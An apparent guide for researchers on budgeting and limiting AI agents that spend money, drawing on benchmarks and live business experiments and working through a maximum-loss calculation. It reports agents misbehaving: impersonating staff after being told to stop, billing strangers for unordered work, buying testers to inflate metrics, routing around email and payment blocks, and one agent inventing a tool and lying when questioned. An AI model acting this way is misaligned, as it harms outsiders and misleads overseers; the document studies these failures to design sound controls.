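| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 27 | 20 | $37.7 |
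| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 23 | 16 | $58.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 24 | 12 | $58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 27 | 7 | $58.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 25 | 12 | $66.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 23 | 9 | $65.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 20 | 2 | $70.8 |

The three models that passed 79 tasks made no payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Astra encountered 127 traps and fell for none, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each accepted one wrong delivery.

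Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but only seven of the adversarial ones, so a researcher who tested only whether it could work within a budget would have missed the failures.

Sellers asked for a second payment 108 times, and the agents paid 52 times. The seller starts these duplicates, unlike those an agent causes by retrying after an error. Sonnet 5.5 paid again all nine times a seller asked, and Opus 5.5 refused all nine times. Anthropic makes both models, so the developer is a poor guide to how a model handles money. Agents fell for a smaller share of quotes above the list price, 60 of 343. Repeat charges and inflated quotes accounted for 112 of the 141 times an agent fell for a trap.

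In the valuation task, Opus and Sonnet had each spent 1.2 cents when a seller asked for another tenth of a cent for a filing sheet they had already bought. Sonnet paid, bringing its total to 1.3 cents. Opus refused and bought the sheet from another seller for a full cent, bringing its total to 2.2 cents. Opus passed and Sonnet failed, but an experimenter who compared only their balances would have preferred Sonnet, even though it was cheated. Paying again cost less this time, but a seller who learns that an agent always pays twice can keep asking.

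### Estimating waste

Chen and colleagues also gave the models 76 research questions that required live data. One, with a 6-cent limit for data, asked why the odds of a US interest-rate cut had jumped on Polymarket, a betting market. GPT-6 Astra spent 1.2 cents, found that the movement was actually in bets on a rate increase, and scored 72 out of 100. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent 2.25 cents without checking that it had the right meeting, and scored zero. GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each paid 0.75 cents for the same price data, but GLM scored 87 and Luna scored zero.

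The last column of the table combines the two sets of tasks. The cost of a task is what the agent paid sellers plus the cost of running the model (inference). If the agent fails a payment task, the whole cost counts as waste. For a research answer, the wasted share of the cost is the share of points the answer missed, so if an answer cost $1 and scored 80 out of 100, 20 cents counts as waste.

Chen and colleagues then assume that a client spends $50 of every $100 on each kind of task. Claude Fable 5.2 wasted 2.7% of its payment spending and 39.2% of its research spending, which gives

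50 × 0.027 + 50 × 0.392 ≈ $21.

The estimate depends on several debatable choices:

- **Missed points count as lost money.** An answer that scores 60 might be good enough for one client and useless to another who needed the missing fact.
- **Inference counts as spending.** Of the $50 that Fable spent on research, only about 15 cents would have gone to sellers. Similarly, one duplicate payment of a tenth of a cent makes the whole cost of a payment task count as waste.
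- **Expensive answers count more.** GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the points on an average question, but 65.5% after weighting by cost, because it tended to spend more on the questions it answered badly.
- **The equal split affects the ranking.** Fable 5.2 wastes the least until payment tasks make up about 83% of spending. GPT-6.1 Sol then does best up to about 97%, and GPT-6 Astra above that.

The order at the top is also uncertain, since Fable's 95% confidence interval of $12.5 to $29.4 includes the estimates for GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models in the test, first scored the research answers, although the researchers reviewed every score by hand. These problems are too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but an experimenter who uses Fable won't necessarily lose $21 of every $100.

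Each task's budget covered only payments to sellers, but inference made up between 58% and 99.9% of the models' research costs. This may be the most useful finding for an experimenter, because it means an agent with $20 in its wallet can cost far more than $20. The experimenter therefore also needs a spending limit with the company that provides the model.

### Losses in live experiments

The first Project Vend shop's instructions gave it a starting balance and warned that it could go bankrupt, but it still lost money, largely because of how it sold things. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius offered prices without checking what the cubes cost. According to Anthropic, the steepest drop in the shop's value came from buying many cubes and selling them at a loss. Claudius also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink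 that costs $15 online, and gave away items, including a cube.

A limit on purchases doesn't prevent sales at a loss. Suppose Claudius had a $100 limit per order, bought a cube for $90 and sold it for $60. The order would be within the limit, but the shop would lose $30. A checkout system that blocks sales below cost would prevent that loss.

The Stockholm café's agent, Mona, wasted money mostly through small orders. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, drawing on Andon Labs' own May 2026 post, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to make expensive emergency orders from a grocery service.

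A low limit per purchase might have increased delivery fees by leading the agent to place even smaller orders. A weekly limit on the number of orders per supplier would have helped more.

Mona also made some good deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes that people could exchange for coffee. The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, but that is revenue rather than profit.

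In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, gave an agent named Saul 24 hours to promote a bathroom diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. Saul ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Saul started with $350 and spent $99.50 on 50 testers from a user-testing service. It designed the campaign to encourage the testers to pay for the app, so it was buying customers to improve its numbers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, which probably includes the cost of running the model.

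The instructions may explain some of this. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚杏娟, 2026), a Chinese article about the experiment, gives the full prompt, which told Saul that the company would close unless revenue and user numbers grew significantly, and that unspent money would count for nothing. These instructions gave Saul a reason to spend the whole budget, however poor the options.

Saul also had trouble paying. It created a virtual card but couldn't get the security code because the bank's card service was broken. When it tried a second card, its login had expired, and it signed back in with the wrong email address, which had an empty wallet. A bank transfer through Stripe failed because Saul didn't have the bank login, so it emailed the testing service to ask for transfer instructions. These were technical faults rather than controls, but a researcher who blocks an agent's card should expect it to look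 for another way to pay.

Newer models have lost money too. Three models each started five online businesses for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, whose results came out in December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
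| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little, including only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that did nothing would have beaten it. But 77 hours is a short time for a new business to find customers, so an early loss doesn't necessarily mean the agent used bad judgment.

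### Should a good score earn a bigger budget?

Chen and colleagues recommend basing a model's spending authority on its measured performance, and checking receipts and prices before each payment. A researcher might, for example, give Opus 5.5 a $50 wallet and Sonnet 5.5 a $5 one. Software would record everything the agent buys and refuse to pay for the same item twice or accept a quote above the seller's list price.

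The scores may not carry over to live sellers. The benchmark used small budgets and simulated sellers, and ran each model once on each task. A real seller can adapt to a particular agent, as the newsroom staff did when they forged board minutes. Even within the simulation, a model that scored 79 out of 80 could have a true success rate of 93%. BlockRun, which employs the researchers, also runs the gateway the models used to take the test, so it has a commercial interest in people using agents that make payments.

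Fable 5.2 made no payment errors in Chen and colleagues' simulation, then lost money on all five of its live businesses. The losses don't show that the score was wrong, since nothing suggests that sellers cheated Fable in the live test. But a payment score may cover little, because paying the right amount to the right seller is a different skill from deciding what is worth buying.

The test used to set an agent's budget matters a lot. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a simulation in which 18 models ran online shops, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning 100,000 into more than 1.4 million, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. A researcher who set budgets by profit would have given the largest budget to one of the easiest models to defraud.

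A score also applies to only one version of a model. Fable 5.1 passed 20 of the adversarial tasks and Fable 5.2 passed 25, but a newer version could also do worse, so a researcher should test again after an update.

A model that falls for nearly every trap in a simulation is unlikely to do well with real sellers, so a low score is a good reason to keep the budget small. A high score is weaker evidence of how the model will perform, because live sellers may use tricks the test left out.

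The receipt and price checks seem to be the stronger half of the proposal because they work the same way whichever model is shopping. If they had worked perfectly, they would have prevented up to 79% of the successful scams in the benchmark. But they would be harder to apply in ordinary shops. A second charge may be a legitimate subscription renewal, and a store that wants to overcharge can raise its list price, so the software would have to compare prices across several stores. Neither check would catch a store that delivers the wrong item.

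### Small purchases that harm other people

The price of a purchase is a poor guide to the harm it can do. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs repeated its experiment with seven models, giving each one $300, a computer, an email address and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. Together the models spent about $360 and earned nothing from customers, but they sent 2,797 emails and billed strangers for $12,431, about 35 times what they had spent.

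Most of the invoices came from Quinn, an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Quinn offered paid audits of software projects and emailed the projects' owners. When its email provider limited its messages, it bought a subscription to Mailjet, a bulk email service, and sent another 113 emails before Mailjet blocked it. It then used Stripe, which automatically emails invoices to customers, to send 50 invoices of $49 to $599 for work nobody had ordered. Quinn had considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action." After recipients complained, Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and canceled the invoices.

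Quinn needed very little money for this. A card limited to email and software companies would have approved the Mailjet subscription, an ordinary business purchase. Sending an invoice isn't a purchase, so a spending limit doesn't apply.

The invoices could also have let Quinn spend more than its original $300 if some recipients had paid and the money had gone into Quinn's bank account, as a shop's sales normally would. The invoices averaged $247, so two payments of that size would have brought in $494. A researcher who lets an agent keep its revenue should set a total spending limit as well as a starting balance.

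Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected 373 addresses from a forum thread for job seekers and emailed them offers to rewrite their résumés. One recipient complained of getting about three emails a day. The emails cost the experimenters little, but they bothered people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

Agents can buy many other harmful things cheaply:

- For a few dollars, a people-search website might sell a woman's home address. A customer could get an agent to buy it by claiming to be an old friend, when he is really a former partner she has moved away from.
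- An agent told to increase a café's sales could spend $25 on fake one-star reviews of a competitor.
- An agent that runs a food shop could save $15 by buying chicken from a seller that doesn't keep it cold, and make its customers ill.

The KTH agents that spent their $5 gave it to charity, but their prompt would have allowed them to buy the address instead, and the $5 cap would not have protected the woman.

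An agent can cause harm without spending money. Mona wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After staff told it to stop, it did the same with another employee's name.

Financial pressure may make harmful choices more likely. In *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026), agents ran simulated businesses that often went bankrupt. The researchers found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents used, and that the tools offering a way out were often harmful, such as those for dark web activities. The researchers put those options in the simulation, so the results can't show how often an agent would go looking for them. But Saul fits the pattern, since it turned to deception as its deadline approached. A small budget combined with a threat of bankruptcy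 could therefore reduce the experimenter's possible loss while increasing the risk to other people.

The first Project Vend shop protected outsiders differently. Claudius believed it was emailing wholesalers, but its email tool couldn't send real messages, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler. A mistaken order or a false claim in an email could reach only the people running the experiment. This made the shop less realistic, and an experiment that needs real sellers can't use the same arrangement for everything. Such an experiment could still restrict the agent's email to a short list of sellers, which would have stopped both the résumé offers and Quinn's emails to strangers. The invoices would have needed a separate block, because Stripe sent them.

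## Choosing the limits for one experiment

Suppose a researcher has built a small web app that turns recipes into shopping lists and wants to know whether an AI agent can find users for it. The agent has two weeks and $300, and it needs a domain name, advertising and paid testers.

The researcher loads $300 into a separate balance for the experiment, turns off automatic top-up, and issues three virtual cards through Stripe. Each card has a total limit that never resets.

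| Purchase | Control | Total limit | Who holds the card details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | The agent proposes a name; the researcher approves it and pays with a single-use card | $20 | The researcher |
| Advertising | Card works only with the ad company | $150 | The ad company, after the researcher enters them |
| Testers | Single-use card that works only with the testing service | $130 | The agent |

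**Domain name.** The researcher buys the domain because the issuer can't see which name the money is for. The researcher also turns off automatic renewal.

For advertising, the agent gets a login that can run campaigns but can't see or change the payment method. Setting up the account beforehand also avoids login problems. Bottleneck Labs reports that login errors at Apple Ads and Meta Ads made it hard for Saul, the agent promoting a bathroom diary app, to buy any advertising.

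**Testers.** The agent needs the card number because it has to pay on the testing service's checkout page. Saul paid $99.50 for 50 testers, so $130 would buy about 65 at the same rate. The researcher reads the agent's instructions to testers before handing over the card, to keep the agent from buying customers, as Saul tried to do.

The agent can email only the ad company and the testing service, which keeps it from sending spam. Andon Labs had a similar rule for the 15 online businesses it let agents run. Faisal reports that the company banned cold outreach (unrequested messages to strangers).

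### Calculating the maximum loss

The maximum loss is the most the researcher could end up paying if everything the controls permit goes wrong. It has four parts:

1. **Card limits.** The three cards can approve $300.
2. **Charges above the limits.** Some card networks let online stores collect up to 15% more than the issuer approved, which adds $45.
3. **Refills.** Automatic top-up is off and the limits never reset, so this is $0.
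4. **Debts outside the cards.** The researcher could owe money for advertising and for running the model.

Suppose the ad company runs ads first and charges the card whenever the unpaid bill reaches $50. Three charges use up the card's $150 limit. The ads keep running until the bill reaches $50 again. The issuer declines the fourth charge, but the researcher still owes the $50.

Model usage could cost much more. Bottleneck Labs tested seven business agents for 72 hours and spent about $2,800 on model usage, or $400 per agent. At that rate, an agent running nonstop for two weeks would cost about $1,870. The researcher therefore sets a hard limit of $500 with the model provider and runs the agent for one session a day. Both weeks should fall in the same calendar month, because these limits usually reset monthly.

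The maximum loss is then

$300 + $45 + $0 + ($50 + $500) = $895.

This total is nearly three times the agent's budget, and more than half of it is spending on the model. It excludes force posts, which have no fixed ceiling, and any small overshoot of the provider's limit.

The maximum can fall during the experiment. If the domain costs $14, the single-use card closes and the unused $6 can't be spent. Once the registrar has collected its $14, it also can't use the 15% allowance. This lowers the domain's share of the maximum from $23 to $14 and the total to $886.

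### Changing one setting

If the researcher turns automatic top-up back on, the maximum loss stays at $895, because the total limits still stop the cards at $300. If the researcher had relied on the $300 balance instead of setting total limits, top-up would have removed the only cap on purchases.

Suppose top-up is off, but the agent can create cards. Stripe lets customers with the right access ask an agent to create both cards and cardholders, so a limit on the original cardholder might not cover the new card. The new card draws on the same $300, so the issuer still stops approving purchases at about that amount. But the agent can now pay any seller, including a cloud provider that bills afterwards. Debts outside the cards could exceed $550, so $895 is no longer an upper limit.

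Stripe limits a new card to $500 a day by default, so with both settings on, one extra card could add $7,000 to the total over 14 days if the account that funds the top-ups has the money.

| Settings | Purchases the issuer could approve | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | $300 | $895 |
| Automatic top-up on | $300 | $895 |
| Agent can create cards | About $300 | $895 plus any new debts |
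| Both | $7,300 with one extra card | $8,945 plus any new debts |

Each additional card can add as much as $8,050 in spending, including the 15% allowance. Purchases can go far beyond $300 only if the card limits and the balance both fail to stop them.

### Testing the limits before the run

Stripe's *Testing Issuing* describes a sandbox, a practice version of an account that uses imaginary money. The researcher can simulate purchases there and watch what the controls do. For the testers' card, useful tests include the following, with a new test card for each:

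| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The testing service requests $131 | Stripe declines it because it is over the limit |
| Another shop requests $20 | The researcher's server declines it |
| The testing service charges $99.50 twice | Stripe approves the first charge and declines the second |
| The testing service requests $99.50 while the server is off | Stripe declines it under the fallback setting |
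| The testing service gets approval for $99.50 and collects $114 | The charge goes through and the researcher gets an alert |
| A merchant submits a $25 force post | The charge goes through and the researcher gets an alert |

The last two tests check whether the researcher would notice a charge that the controls can't stop. The sandbox lets a tester collect any amount, and collect it several times, so these tests don't show what a real store could collect.

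The researcher should also use the agent's own login and keys to try to raise a limit, create a card and add money to the balance. All three attempts should fail.

Sandbox cards don't work in real shops, so the agent should make at least one small live purchase with a spare card. Bottleneck Labs acknowledged that it hadn't adequately tested for the card fault that stopped Saul's first payment and took up part of a 24-hour experiment.

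The card tests don't show whether the agent will agree to pay twice, so the researcher can check that with a fake seller that asks for a second payment. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested paid again in almost half of such cases.

### What to keep in the record

An experimenter who keeps only the card statement will know what the agent bought but not what it tried to buy. A fuller record includes:

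- every payment attempt, with the time, seller and amount
- whether the issuer, the researcher's server or a fallback setting made each decision, and why
- the exact message the agent saw after a declined payment, and what it did next
- the amount each store finally collected
- every limit, including any changes during the run
- everything the researcher told the agent about its budget
- each time a person stepped in

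Bottleneck Labs saved screenshots along with every message, tool call and piece of reasoning, and published the results. Researchers who do this should remove card numbers before publishing.

The agent can also keep a log of its reasons. Liapakis's *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month* describes how a marketing consultant gave an agent $1,500 and control of a Meta advertising account for 31 days. For each decision, the agent wrote down what it expected to happen, how confident it was and what would make it reconsider. The log ran to more than 5,500 lines.

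An agent's reports can be false, however. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes an agent running on GPT-5 that said it had a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart so that a person could approve the order. The agent had no such tool, and it kept inventing details when an employee questioned it. The researcher should therefore compare the agent's log with the issuer's records.

### How limits change the findings

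Spending limits are part of an experiment's conditions, so they can affect its results as well as its cost.

**Declined payments.** Blocked agents often try another route. Saul looked for other ways to pay when its card failed, and Quinn turned to invoices when its email was limited. The agent running on Grok 4.5 also sent invoices after reaching an email limit, billing strangers $81. But none of these cases involved an issuer enforcing a spending limit, and there was no comparison group. No published study seems to have compared what the same agent does after an approved payment and after a declined one. A researcher could do this by declining one ordinary purchase in a random half of the runs.

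A small budget can hide both good and bad behavior. Liapakis's agent found its first clearly successful ad on day 12. Its advertising budget until then was $50 a day, so it could have spent about $600 by that point. An agent with $150 might run out of money while still testing ads and look less capable than it is. At Liapakis's cost of $6.14 per sign-up, $150 would buy only about 24 sign-ups, too few to tell a fairly good campaign from a mediocre one.

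A small budget can also hide waste. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave agents an expensive research tool and tasks that they could solve with cheap evidence. A Gemini model used the tool in 1.4% of tasks with a tight or medium budget, but in 19.4% with a loose one. A test with only the tight budget would have missed most of this waste. GPT-5.4 didn't use the tool at any budget, so a larger budget doesn't always reveal more waste.

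These were simulated costs. Live experiments have used budgets from $5 to $100,000, but they also differed in task, model and length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the budget. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that do research, makes the budget a variable and keeps the rest fixed. The researcher with the recipe app could do the same by running the task with budgets of $100, $300 and $900.

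Using three separate cards also restricts how the agent can divide its money, so the researcher learns less about how it would choose to divide it. To study that choice, the researcher could raise the limits on the advertising and testing cards to $280 each and set a $300 total limit on the cardholder. The maximum loss would stay about the same.

**Telling the agent its limit.** The best evidence on this concerns tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that were told about an enforced token cap with agents that had the same cap but read a neutral sentence of similar length instead. The agents repaired short computer programs, and each group in the main test had 544 runs.

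| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens used per repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, apart from a hidden 40,000-token ceiling | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Cap, agent not told | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, agent told | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap itself cut the success rate by 20 percentage points. Capped agents succeeded 57.9% of the time when told about the cap and 53.5% when told nothing, but the neutral sentence helped at least as much. It mentioned that the task was part of an evaluation, which may have affected the agents' behavior. A researcher testing whether announcing a budget matters should therefore compare the announcement with another sentence rather than with no message.

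This result may not carry over to the recipe app. The main model was a 30-billion-parameter open model, much weaker than the best current ones. An agent repairing a short program also has few ways to economize, whereas an agent with $300 can choose cheaper ads or pay fewer testers.

Other evidence suggests that knowing the budget can affect how an agent behaves. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that agents that could see their remaining budget while searching the web chose different strategies depending on whether it was high or low. Liapakis thinks that knowing the end date made the advertising agent cautious, so it stuck with ads that already worked, but this was a single run with no comparison.

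It makes sense to tell the agent about the $300, because a person hired for this job would need to know the budget. The wording should stay the same in every run. It should not say that unspent money is worthless, as Saul's prompt did, unless the researcher wants to study the pressure to spend.

### A generous budget or a tight one

The best reason to combine a generous budget with close review is that the agent has room to show what it would do, and reviewers can catch harm that spending limits miss. In one of Andon Labs' vending machine businesses, an agent sold store credit worth $50,000 for $1,000 and offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It estimated that filling its orders would cost $493,345, but it had only about $1,001 in its account. After someone questioned the plan, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and canceled the orders. Human review also stopped an agent's email asking the Massachusetts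 Institute of Technology (MIT) about licensing algorithms for a customer who had pretended to have $1 million.

In the recipe app example, tripling the budget from $300 to $900 adds $690 to the maximum loss. The total less than doubles, to $1,585, because the cost of running the model stays the same.

Close review takes a lot of staff time, and reviewers can affect the results when they step in. Liapakis left the advertising agent alone for 21 days, then changed the sign-up form to accept only business email addresses. The cost per sign-up rose to more than $50, the biggest drop in performance in the experiment.

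The best reason for a tight budget is that it limits spending when nobody is watching, since an agent may not stop by itself when a task is going badly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user early. A tight budget also makes it cheaper to repeat an experiment. Ten runs with $300 each show how much an agent's behavior varies, which one run with $3,000 can't do because its result might be unusually good or bad.

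For a first experiment, the tight budget seems better, combined with a daily review of the agent's messages and plans. If the agents stop with money left, a larger budget probably wouldn't change much. If most of them use up the advertising card while still testing ads, the next runs should have a larger budget, because the limit ended the experiment before the researcher could see whether the agents' approach worked.
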